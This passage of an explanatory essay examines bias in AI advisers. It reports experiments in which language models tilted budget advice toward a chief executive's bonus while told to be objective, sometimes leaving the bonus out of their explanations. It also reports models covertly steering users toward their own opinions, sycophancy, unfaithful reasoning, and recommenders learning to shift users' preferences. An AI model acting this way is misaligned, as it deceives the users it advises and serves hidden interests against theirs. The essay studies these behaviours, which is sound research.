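*Loyalty Capture* tested eight models as advisers to a fictional company on whether to keep funding a research programme or a marketing campaign. A document showed the models that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to reach this target in half the trials and $30,000 short in the other half, where cutting the spending would close the gap. The instructions told the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and always told it to be objective.

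When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, or a little over $6,000. Those reporting to the auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3%. Some of the extra cutting could be reasonable, since a company may have other reasons to worry about a missed target. The experiment therefore measures loyalty by the difference between the two groups, which is 3.8 percentage points and only weakly significant (p = 0.065, one-sided test).

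A follow-up gives firmer support. The model always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 points when it went to the other executive. Models also did not detectably respond to the shortfall when the spending was on equipment that did not affect operating income. In another follow-up, the documents stated how much future value the cut would destroy, and the gap between reporting to the chief executive and to the auditor was 7.8 points. The gap falls to 4.2 points if the estimate includes a model that the researchers excluded after seeing its results.

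Only five of the eight models responded clearly in the main experiment, and several of the eight were small or already dated when tested. The stake was also mentioned in the documents, so the experiment is evidence about prompted behaviour.

When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive were more likely to treat it as a goal, to calculate whether the cut would secure it, and to mention the company's long-term value only to dismiss it. The largest and most reliable increase was in how often they made this calculation, which rose by 14.5 points, compared with 4.2 for models reporting to the auditor. The models mentioned the bonus openly in many of their explanations, including 41% of those addressed to the auditor when the company was short of its target. They often presented it as an ordinary business consideration, although it should have had no bearing on their advice.

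Adding an instruction that identified the bonus as a conflict of interest and said it must not influence the recommendation reduced the bonus's effect from 9.7 points to 1.9 across four models. A more general instruction to identify any conflicts before making a recommendation reduced the effect by about a quarter, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no improvement.

The order of the documents made almost no difference. The effect was 12.0 points when models read about the investment first and 11.5 when they read about the bonus first. This is compatible with the finding of Gneezy and colleagues that timing matters for people, because the models read both documents before answering, whereas the human advisers in the later group had already judged the investments when they heard about the commission. A closer equivalent would require the model to commit to a judgment before it read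 about the bonus.

### Models that steer people towards their own opinions

A model can also have a bias that nothing in the prompt suggests. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured how far models pull users towards the models' own opinions in *Advising or Convincing?*. They wrote or adapted 220 questions with no agreed answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. They put these to GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and three models whose internal workings outsiders can inspect (Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B).

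They first forced each model to choose between two opposing answers, six times per question, and took the side it favoured as its position. They then started fresh conversations of three types:

- In the advocacy version, the model had to make the strongest case for a given side.
- In the hypothetical version, the user said that someone had asked them the question, mentioned leaning towards one side, and wanted help thinking it through.
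- In the advice version, the user leaned the same way but faced the decision personally.

Each version covered both sides of every question. Two other language models scored the replies on a scale from −4 to +4, which the researchers then arranged so that positive scores meant support for the tested model's own side. Let s₊ be the score when the user asks for or leans towards that side, and s₋ the score when the user asks for or leans towards the other. Then

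own influence = (s₊ + s₋) / 2,

ask influence = (s₊ − s₋) / 2.

A model that fully supports whichever side the user leans towards scores +4 and −4, which gives an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that argues for its own side regardless of the user's leaning scores +4 both times, which gives an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0.

Most replies are less extreme. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, held that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply to a user who leaned against asking scored +2.0, and its reply to a user who already agreed scored +1.5. These scores give an own influence of 1.75 and an ask influence of −0.25. In both replies, the model offered to test the user's view rather than just confirm it, and ended up supporting its own position.

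In the advocacy version, all six models argued for either side at close to full strength. Ask influence averaged 3.87 and own influence was near zero, so every model was able to set its position aside. They behaved very differently in the hypothetical version, even on public policy, the subject on which they pushed their own views least. The last column of this table covers all five subjects, and the others cover public policy only:

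| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict | Critical replies that state the model's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user, while Grok pushed its own view much harder. Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, since all six can argue either side. This inference is reasonable, but they did not compare training methods, so they cannot say which part of training is responsible.

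Across all subjects, 31% of replies in the hypothetical version criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and 85% of those never stated a view as the model's own. Models criticised the user's position 46% of the time when it opposed their own and 16% of the time when it matched, so their opinions affected the criticism.

The 85% figure is easy to misread, however. Half the users in the experiment leaned each way, so about a quarter of the critical replies must have gone to users whose position the model shared, where it had no competing view to conceal. A reply could also count as undisclosed even if its verdict was blunt. Grok began every reply about cancelling student debt with "No", which is clearly not neutral, but it almost never presented its verdicts as its own opinions. Models disclosed a view somewhat more often when the user faced the decision personally (15% of all replies) than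 in the hypothetical version (8%).

For the three open models, Pradhan and colleagues also examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the side in the prompt matched the model's own. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but the probe still identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. A probe trained on one version of the request also worked on the others.

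A probe may detect information that has no effect on the answer, so the researchers pushed the model's activations away from its own side while it replied. Qwen's average score in the hypothetical version moved from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's did not. A random push of the same size had little effect. In the advocacy version, the original push barely changed the replies. The signal therefore seems to influence the model's help with a decision, but not the arguments it is told to write. The full-strength push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong left 96% usable and moved them in the same direction. The probe may also partly detect a broader assistant persona.

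Pradhan and colleagues measured how models pull users towards the models' own opinions, not towards choices that earn revenue. AI companies don't earn more when users turn against cancelling student debt. The questions about trusting AI are closer to a commercial interest, but the influence scores measure only how hard a model pushes its side, not which side it takes. Still, the study makes a learned commercial bias easier to imagine, because the models favoured positions that nobody had mentioned to them, usually without saying so.

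### What would count as a model knowing of its bias?

In the earlier example, the tilted budgeting assistant tells a user to stay even though they would gain $3 a month by cancelling. Training could have produced this advice in two ways. The assistant could estimate the gain correctly at $3 but apply a $5 threshold for recommending cancellation. Or it could underestimate every gain by $5, arrive at −$2, and apply the correct threshold of zero. For any user, both versions would give the same advice.

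The accurate assistant is like Chen and Gesche's advisers who recommended A to get the bonus and then chose something else for themselves. The assistant that underestimates gains is more like the Canadian advisers who bought the funds they recommended. If knowing of a bias means giving advice that contradicts one's own correct estimate, only the accurate assistant knows of its bias.

A probe could in principle distinguish them by reading the estimated gain from the activations. But training the probe would require the true gain for many users, the benchmark that companies usually lack. Pradhan and colleagues avoided this problem by using the models' own forced choices as labels.

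A stricter standard would require the model's activations to encode that its advice would differ if the operator had nothing to gain. None of these experiments shows a model meeting it. Ministral's activations reveal whether it agrees with the user, which is different from whether its reply is pushing the user. Even the accurate assistant could apply a $5 threshold without representing where the threshold came from. Many people would fail this standard too, including an adviser who remembers the bonus but sincerely believes it made no difference.

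A model's behaviour can provide some evidence of which assistant it resembles. If someone told both assistants to ignore the company's revenue, the accurate one could correct its advice by dropping the threshold, while the other would have nothing obvious to correct. The models in *Loyalty Capture* responded to the explicit warning much as the accurate assistant would. This is suggestive at best, because a model might react to a warning by shifting its advice against the company, without having had a better estimate beforehand.

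Reading the assistant's reasoning would be of limited help. The assistant that underestimates gains would write that the user is $2 a month better off staying, and would be reporting its estimate faithfully. The accurate assistant might write the same thing. Williams and colleagues found that rewarding a model's answers can be enough to produce reasoning that defends them. If both assistants write sincere-looking reasoning nearly every time, the reasoning is almost no evidence of which one wrote it. Williams and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models' written reasoning did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

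Reasoning that looks incriminating calls for similar caution. In the *Loyalty Capture* trial where a model worked out that dropping a research programme would earn the chief executive the bonus, the explanation it sent cited the lead chemist's departure and left out the bonus. The omission alone does not show whether the model was concealing the bonus, because the explanation was also shorter than the reasoning and had a different purpose.

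The two assistants harm users equally but need different remedies. Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that banning commissions would not change the advice of human advisers who believe in expensive funds, and suggest better education or screening instead. Similarly, an assistant that had learned to underestimate how much users gain by leaving would keep doing so after its operator stopped charging for subscriptions, until someone retrained it on better estimates of those gains.

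## What game theory predicts of an adviser who wants the user back

The A/B test calculations assumed that users could only stay or leave. Users who suspect bias can also discount the advice, and an adviser that expects this may do better by changing what it tells them. Game theory studies this mutual adjustment by looking for equilibria, in which each side does as well as it can given how the other behaves. An adviser "wants" an outcome only in the sense that the outcome gives it a higher payoff, so the results can apply to a chatbot without motives if training or A/B tests push it towards higher payoffs. A given model may still not have learned to follow the incentive.

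### Why a known bias makes advice vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of "cheap talk", meaning messages that an adviser can send at no loss to itself and that the user cannot verify. The adviser learns a fact about the world, called the state, and sends a message. The user then chooses an action, which determines how well both do. The user knows how large the adviser's bias is.

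Suppose the budgeting assistant's operator also runs a savings account, and a user asks what share of their spare income to put into it. The best share for the user, x, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The user's loss is the squared distance between the share they choose and x, and the adviser's loss is the squared distance between that share and x + b. Let the bias b be 0.05, so the adviser wants every user to put in five percentage points more than is best for them.

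Exact answers are not stable in this game. If the user believed them, the adviser would add 0.05 to the truth. A user who knew this would subtract 0.05, so the adviser would add 0.10, and so on. Vague answers can avoid this because exaggerating would then lead the user to choose a much higher action than the adviser wants. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals x lies in, and the user picks the middle of that interval.

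At the cutoff t between two neighbouring intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages. If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one ℓ′, their midpoints are t − ℓ/2 and t + ℓ′/2. The adviser's preferred action, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 0.2 longer than the one below it. Four intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the total is only 1. Three intervals fit if the shortest has length ℓ, where 3ℓ + 0.6 = 1. This gives ℓ = 2/15 and puts the cutoffs at 2/15 and 7/15.

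| Message | Best share for the user | Share the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "A little" | 0 to 13% | 7% |
| "A moderate amount" | 13 to 47% | 30% |
| "A lot" | 47 to 100% | 73% |

The top interval is four times as long as the bottom one, so advice is vaguest where it favours the operator. The advice is still useful. Users' average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice, and they save the right amount on average. The bias also hurts the adviser. Its average loss is 0.018, but would be 0.0025 if it could convince users that it always told the truth.

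With this bias, an equilibrium can have at most three messages, and there are also equilibria with fewer. In a "babbling" equilibrium, users ignore everything the adviser tells them, so the adviser has no reason to make its messages informative. When b is 0.25 or higher, babbling is the only equilibrium.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role and told them the state, the bias and the payoffs. The models reported the state plus their bias, rather than the vague messages that the theory predicts. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their figures were within 0.002 of that sum. With a bias of 0.12, their messages scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means fully revealing the state, while the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.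 When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99% of messages, so at least some of them could work out the strategy but did not use it unprompted.

This evidence comes from prompting. The exaggeration would achieve the adviser's aim with users who believed the figure, but it would gain the adviser nothing with users who knew the pattern, because they could subtract the bias and recover the truth.

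### Users who take advice at face value

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, bring such users into the model. A fraction α of users believe the message m literally, and the rest work out the true state x from it. Everyone hears the same message, and the adviser cares about the average response:

(1 − α)x + αm.

The adviser wants this average to equal x + b, so it sends

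m = x + b/α.

Suppose the adviser wants people to save $50 a month more than is best for them, and a quarter of them are naive. It overstates the right amount by $200, so when the right amount is $300, it recommends $500. The naive quarter save $500, while the others subtract $200 and save $300. The average is $350, the amount the adviser wanted.

The advice is now precise but inflated, whereas a known bias made it vague but right on average. The harm falls entirely on naive users, and it grows as fewer users are naive. If only a tenth are, the adviser overstates by $500. Teaching people to discount the advice therefore protects those who learn but increases the harm to those who don't.

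The formula assumes an amount with no upper limit. On a scale that stops at 100%, the adviser can't keep exaggerating near the top, so its advice reveals the exact state only up to some point below 100%. Above that point, different states can lead to the same advice. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, finds similar bunching at the top of the scale when users are sophisticated but the adviser incurs some penalty for lying.

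A chatbot also writes a separate reply to each person. Kartik and colleagues show that in this case, an adviser that cannot tell whether a particular user is naive still inflates its advice by more than b. If it could tell, it would overstate by exactly b to naive users, since those users would not discount the message. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings did learn to distinguish susceptible users from the rest.

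When every user knows about the operator's bias, the bias only makes its advice less credible, so the operator would do better to remove it. But when some users are naive, Kartik and colleagues point out, a firm profits from deceiving them and may not separate advice from sales unless the law requires it.

Some evidence suggests that people allow for bias they can see. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, with or without a chatbot. The chatbot offered more arguments for whichever side the person already leaned towards. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with a chatbot than without one. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect the flattery and discount it, which would also explain why the effect was weaker among people who seldom use AI. Users have much less opportunity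 to learn how to correct for a covert commercial bias.

### A chatbot that gains whenever the conversation continues

The savings adviser wants slightly more than the user does. A chatbot that earns its operator money through engagement may instead gain from every continued conversation, whether or not the conversation helps the user. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional support chatbot of this kind. The chatbot can tell users that they need support or that they are fine, and users keep talking only if they think they are likely enough to need support.

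Let p be the share of users who need support and c the probability at which a user will continue, with p below c. The chatbot does best by always telling people who need support that they do, and telling people who are fine the same thing with probability

p/(1 − p) × (1 − c)/c.

If p is 20% and c is 50%, the adviser misleads a quarter of the users who are fine. That is as many users as need support, so the message is right half the time, which is just enough for users to believe it. As a result, 40% of users keep talking, when none would have done so without the message.

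More sceptical users (those with a higher c) hear fewer false messages, as do users with some insight into their own state. If users' own impressions are right 75% of the time, a chatbot can mislead them only a third as often and still convince those who feel fine.

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception does not reduce users' expected payoff, but this is true only in comparison with a chatbot that gives no information. In this example, people choose correctly 80% of the time whether they get no message or use the misleading chatbot. An honest chatbot would raise this to 100%, so the tilt removes the entire benefit of the advice.

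The model also assumes that training fixes the chatbot's rule in advance and that users know the rule. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk describes language models better, because an AI adviser cannot commit to a policy that users can verify. In that case, a chatbot that always gained from engagement would tell everyone they needed support. Users who understood this would ignore the message, and only naive users would stay.

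### Advice that users cannot judge afterwards

These models leave out what happens when the user discovers how good the advice was. With some purchases, the buyer cannot judge the quality even after using them. Darby and Karni named these "credence goods" in 1973. In the usual example, a car repair, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 survey of this literature distinguishes between experts doing too much, doing too little, and charging for work they never did. It identifies two protections. Liability requires the expert to solve the customer's problem, and verifiability lets customers see which treatment they received. If customers are alike and stay with one expert after the diagnosis, either protection can be enough to get them the right treatment. Verifiability works because experts can then set prices that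 give them the same profit on every treatment, which leaves them no reason to recommend the wrong one. The budgeting assistant's users can see whether they have kept their subscription, but the operator's profits are unequal, since it earns $20 from one answer and nothing from the other.

Language models in the expert's role respond to such rules, though the result depends on the goal in their instructions. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) ran simulations in which models played both the experts and the customers. When the experts were liable, every customer was willing to consult one. The experts then always overcharged, unless the researchers had instructed them to dislike inequality. Experts instructed to maximise the combined payoff of experts and customers also overcharged, since overcharging moves money from customers to experts without changing the total.

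Inderst and Ottaviani's papers, from 2009 onwards, add commissions paid by the sellers of the products. The core of the mechanism is a simple threshold. Let q be the probability that the sponsored option suits the user better than the alternative, f the extra commission on it, and w what the adviser loses by making an unsuitable recommendation. That loss could be a fine or a departing customer. The adviser recommends the sponsored option when

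q > ½ − f/(2w).

With a $100 loss, a $20 commission lowers the threshold from 50% to 40%. As with the budgeting assistant, the bias affects only close calls.

If a rival seller matches the commission, f falls to zero and the adviser's bias between those two products disappears, but a third product that pays no commission remains at a disadvantage. Inderst and Ottaviani also find that commissions can help wary customers by giving the adviser a reason to find out which product suits them. But if customers believe the advice is unbiased, sellers can exploit them with high prices and high commissions.

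The adviser incurs the loss w only if somebody discovers the mistake. If users discover half of mistakes, the expected loss from a mistake is $50 and the threshold falls to 30%. If they discover one in five or fewer, the threshold is zero and the adviser recommends the sponsored option to everyone.

### Does bad advice drive users away?

OpenAI's argument that people return to what is useful implies that the need to retain users discourages biased advice. The commission formula partly supports this. If users always discover mistakes, the threshold rises from 40% to 49% when a lost customer costs the operator $1,000 instead of $100.

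Much of the theory of reputation supports this objection. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, covers the main models. In one, by Mailath and Samuelson, a firm is either competent or inept, and only a competent firm can raise its quality through effort. Customers cannot see effort but can see past quality, and they pay more when they expect better quality. If effort costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always make the effort.

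Concern for its reputation keeps a firm trying only if customers remain somewhat unsure about the firm. If its competence never changed, a firm with a long record of success could stop trying, because one failure would hardly affect its reputation. Customers would foresee this, and the incentive to maintain a reputation would disappear. Customers probably do remain unsure about chatbots, because companies replace them so often that last year's record is weak evidence about this year's model.

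AI advisers are less likely to meet the other condition, that customers can see quality. Iowa State University's *The economics of the automotive repair trade* similarly argues that a garage that does bad repairs should eventually lose its business if customers can detect them, but that new reputations may take a long time to form.

An incentive to retain users should do little to improve an adviser's advice on, say, a pension someone will draw in thirty years, and it can reward bad advice about whether to keep using the adviser.

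Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives the objection some support. When they prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again (p < 0.10). But this sycophancy was prompted, and participants had some chance of noticing it.

Repeat business can also reward an adviser for solving only part of the problem. In the model in *Doing Less for More* (2025), some experts recommend too much treatment for the immediate profit, while others recommend too little because the customer may have to come back and would find it costly to look for another expert. A larger share of honest experts can leave customers worse off, because customers become more willing to accept any recommendation, which gives the dishonest experts more reason to cheat.

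*When not to help* (2025) models the timing of AI advice. Users pay less attention to the adviser after it tells them something they would have got right anyway, and more after it saves them from a mistake or after they ignore it and get something wrong. An adviser planning for long-term engagement would therefore sometimes stay silent when it could help. That may suit a user who dislikes interruptions, but its decision to speak depends on engagement as well as on the user's immediate need.

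### When a good reputation requires bad advice

Even users who follow an adviser's record closely can make its advice worse, if they judge it by signs that honest advice also produces.

**Agreeing with the user.** *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) is about newspapers, but its argument applies to any source whose quality the audience is trying to assess. Suppose a user is 80% sure that renting would suit them better than buying, and thinks the adviser is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 90% of the time). If an ordinary adviser finds evidence for buying, that evidence has a 69% chance of being right, given the user's prior belief.

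If ordinary advisers always reported their findings, they would recommend buying in 26% of cases, while excellent advisers would do so in 20%. Hearing "buy" would therefore lower the user's estimate of the chance that the adviser is excellent from 50% to 43%, and hearing "rent" would raise it to 52%. An ordinary adviser that cares only about its reputation gains by agreeing with the user. In equilibrium, it suppresses about 23% of its findings that favour buying, so it recommends buying in 20% of cases, as an excellent adviser does.

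The incentive reverses if the user will later learn which choice was better. An ordinary adviser that has found evidence for buying can then expect a reputation of 36% from reporting it and 16% from hiding it. Competition also helps in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, because independent sources make the user more likely to learn the truth.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) applies related reasoning to AI companies. In its model, the user does not know how reliable the AI is on their subject, and the company wants it to look as reliable as advertised. The company gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check answers at a constant rate, the company's best policy is to exaggerate, pushing answers away from what the user believes. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy is sycophantic for some answers. No pattern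 of checking makes truthful answers the best policy. Feedback is therefore a weaker safeguard than Gentzkow and Shapiro's model suggests, at least when users choose what to check by how much it surprises them.

**Avoiding the suspicious recommendation.** In Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic has the same payoff as the customer, while a bad one always replaces the engine. New customers can see the mechanic's past repairs, but not whether the cars needed them.

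Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the customer, the wrong one costs $200, and customers start with a 1% suspicion that the mechanic is bad. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine and an honest one does so half the time, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Hiring the mechanic stops being worthwhile once suspicion passes two-thirds. Eight replacements in a row bring it to 72%, even if all eight cars needed a new engine.

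After seven replacements, an honest mechanic has a strong reason to do a tune-up whatever the car needs. This wastes one customer's money but proves that the mechanic is not the bad type. It is worth doing if the mechanic values the next customer at least three-quarters as much as the present one, and if customers always hire a mechanic who has proved honest. The eighth customer foresees a pointless tune-up and stays away. A seventh replacement would therefore end the mechanic's business, so the seventh customer also expects a tune-up and stays away. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, although 99% of mechanics are honest. Wolitzky notes that the mechanic may get some work if customers do not always hire one who has proved honest, but a very patient honest mechanic still earns almost nothing on average.

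In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) find that this result requires customers who are free to stay away, and that any behaviour good enough to attract them must sometimes look like the behaviour of a bad mechanic. The result also depends on each customer coming only once, since Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone has long-run objectives. A subscriber who talks to a chatbot every day has reason to keep testing it after a few suspicious recommendations, so a complete collapse is unlikely. The chatbot could still have an incentive to avoid recommendations that look suspicious.

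**Advising against one's own side.** *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) finds a similar temptation in an adviser that cares only about the user's interests. In the model, an adviser gives advice twice. The user doesn't know whether it shares their goals or always pushes the same option, such as the operator's paid plan. After each decision, the user learns whether the plan was the right choice.

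In the second round, the adviser has no reputation left to protect, so an honest one reports its evidence and a biased one favours the plan regardless. Suppose the adviser's evidence is right 90% of the time, the user thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased, and the plan has an even chance of being right. Advice against the plan lowers the user's estimate of that chance to 10%, but advice in favour raises it only to 63%, because a biased adviser would have said the same. If the user were 90% sure that the adviser was honest, advice in favour would raise the estimate to 83%. An honest adviser therefore has a reason to build a good reputation in the first round, so that its later advice will do more good.

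In the first round, recommending the plan always damages the adviser's reputation, even if the plan turns out to be right, because biased advisers recommend it more often. An honest adviser is therefore tempted to advise against it despite the evidence. If the second decision matters enough, first-round advice carries no information. Morris also finds that concern for reputation restrains biased advisers and helps users work out whether their adviser is biased. Either benefit can outweigh the lost information.

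In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell study an agent that closely resembles a chatbot optimised for retention because it wants the relationship to last as long as possible, whether or not it has anything to offer. They too find that reputational incentives can backfire, and discuss the implications for online content.

These results complicate the search for self-serving bias, because a concern for reputation can both worsen advice and bias it against the operator. Betley and colleagues found Gemini slightly biased against Google, but their experiment does not show that reputation was the cause.

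### Predictions

The models predict effects in different directions because they make different assumptions about what users know. Competition should help when it exposes errors, for instance because users consult several advisers, but may do harm when it only makes leaving easier. The Conversation's *How getting a second opinion can stop you being ripped off* describes this harm among human experts, who are unlikely to see a customer again if they stand their ground. Several of the models include only one adviser, so some of the entries on competition below are extrapolations.

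| Situation | Where tilt is largest | Direction | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users know the bias | No average tilt; a larger stake makes advice vaguer | Neither | Helps if rivals have less at stake |
| Some users are naive | Among naive users, especially when they are few | Towards the operator | Protects only users who learn to discount |
| Adviser gains from every continued conversation | Among users who need little persuading to stay | Towards continuing | Better alternatives make users harder to mislead |
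| One option pays a commission | Close calls, and mistakes that users rarely discover | Towards the higher commission | Matching commissions cancel out; options that pay nothing still lose |
| Users judge quality by agreement | Strong prior beliefs and little feedback | Towards the user's belief | Reduces tilt if rivals expose errors |
| Users suspect a sales motive | Advisers that care a lot about future consultations | Away from the operator | May increase tilt by making it easier to leave |

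## Recommender systems: engagement targets and favouring the platform's own products

Companies have used recommender systems to choose posts, films and products since the 1990s, so researchers have had much longer to study them than chatbots. Most of the evidence comes from deployed products. It can show what a system favours, but rarely whether an engineer coded the preference or the system learned it from data.

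### How a recommender ranks items

Twitter users write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* sets out how such a platform chooses which ones to show. The system removes illegal content, selects a pool of candidate posts, ranks them and inserts advertisements. When the ranking is based on engagement, each post's score adds up predictions of what the user will do:

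score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Twitter's formula had ten predictions of this kind in April 2023, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). A predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

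The operator's interest can affect the ranking through the choice of what to predict, the weights and the candidate pool. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while another has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With equal weights, the first post ranks higher, with a score of 0.105 to the second's 0.06. If replies count 27 times as much as likes, the second ranks higher, with 0.32 to 0.235. If the system leaves a post out of the candidate pool, the post won't be shown, whatever its score would have been.

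### When a longer visit is worth less to the user

A platform that aims only to make its users happy can still serve them badly by maximising engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that the guests have finished the potato crisps and refills the bowl, when some of them may have been hoping the host would take it away.

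In their model, a user views one item after another. The user's considered self gets an average value v from each item until its interest runs out, and after each item there is a probability q that the interest continues. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. But with probability p, an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Someone whose interest has run out can therefore leave only after an item that doesn't trigger the impulse. On average,

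items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose W is 1 and the platform considers three changes to its feed:

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays interesting for longer, but each item is worth less | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
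| Appeals more to impulse | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Each change doubles the length of a visit, so a company that measured only engagement would rate them equally. The feed with less valuable items is like a series of instructional videos that could have been one short video. A chatbot that spread an answer over twice as many messages would have a similar effect, without appealing to anyone's impulses.

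An A/B test could also keep approving changes that make users worse off. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the average visit from six items to nine but cuts its value from 4 to 1. If p goes above 5/6, the value becomes negative and the user stops coming, so engagement rises steadily up to that point and then collapses. This model is relatively optimistic because its users know what an average visit is worth to them. Users who overestimated that value could keep coming back even when visits made them worse off.

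Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users to find out whether longer visits leave them more satisfied.

### What Twitter's ranking favoured

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like each one.

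Tweets in the engagement-based feed were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed. They were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the user's political opponents, and the feed left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users wanted the political tweets in the engagement-based feed 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed.

Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred the engagement-based feed (by 0.06 standard deviations). Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for users' stated preferences overall, but a poor one for political tweets.

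Stated preferences are an imperfect benchmark too. Reordering the tweets by what users said they wanted made the feed less angry and less partisan, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. The reordered feed was still about as hostile to the user's political opponents as the engagement-based feed.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and they rated tweets one by one, which is different from scrolling past them. The study excluded advertisements and compared the feeds at a single point in time.

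Epstein and colleagues found a similar mismatch on X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. Among 715 American users, personal values correlated positively (0.30) with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with the values the ranking promoted. The ranking's heavy weight on replies may explain part of this. Users tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but their replies matched less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. The researchers did not test this explanation causally. In a replication, the mismatch disappeared for Republicans.

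### Recommenders that change what users want

A recommender could also increase engagement by changing its users' preferences. Suppose someone clicks on 30% of balanced news stories and 20% of partisan ones, but would click on 50% of partisan stories after seeing ten of them. A system that maximised the chance of the next click would always show balanced stories, and would get 30 clicks from 100 recommendations. Showing only partisan stories would get 47. A system that maximised total clicks over more than 15 recommendations would therefore do better by showing partisan stories until the user clicked on them more often.

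Evans and Kasirzadeh, in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), showed that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning can learn to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, which made its later ones more successful. Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), found that training a recommender for long-term engagement could shift simulated users' preferences in undesirable ways. They proposed estimating these shifts before a system is deployed and penalising it for causing them.

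Evidence from real platforms is mixed and addresses a narrower question. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues, in which the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other party over periods of up to three months. In a seven-week experiment on X, however, switching people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one made some of their political opinions more conservative (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

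These experiments tested whether a feed changes people, not whether a system had learned to change them because this increased later engagement. Such learning has been shown only in the simulations described here. A ranker trained only to predict the next click is not rewarded for changing users, but A/B tests of retention measure behaviour over weeks, so they could still favour versions that happen to change users in profitable ways.

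### What happens when Amazon runs out of stock

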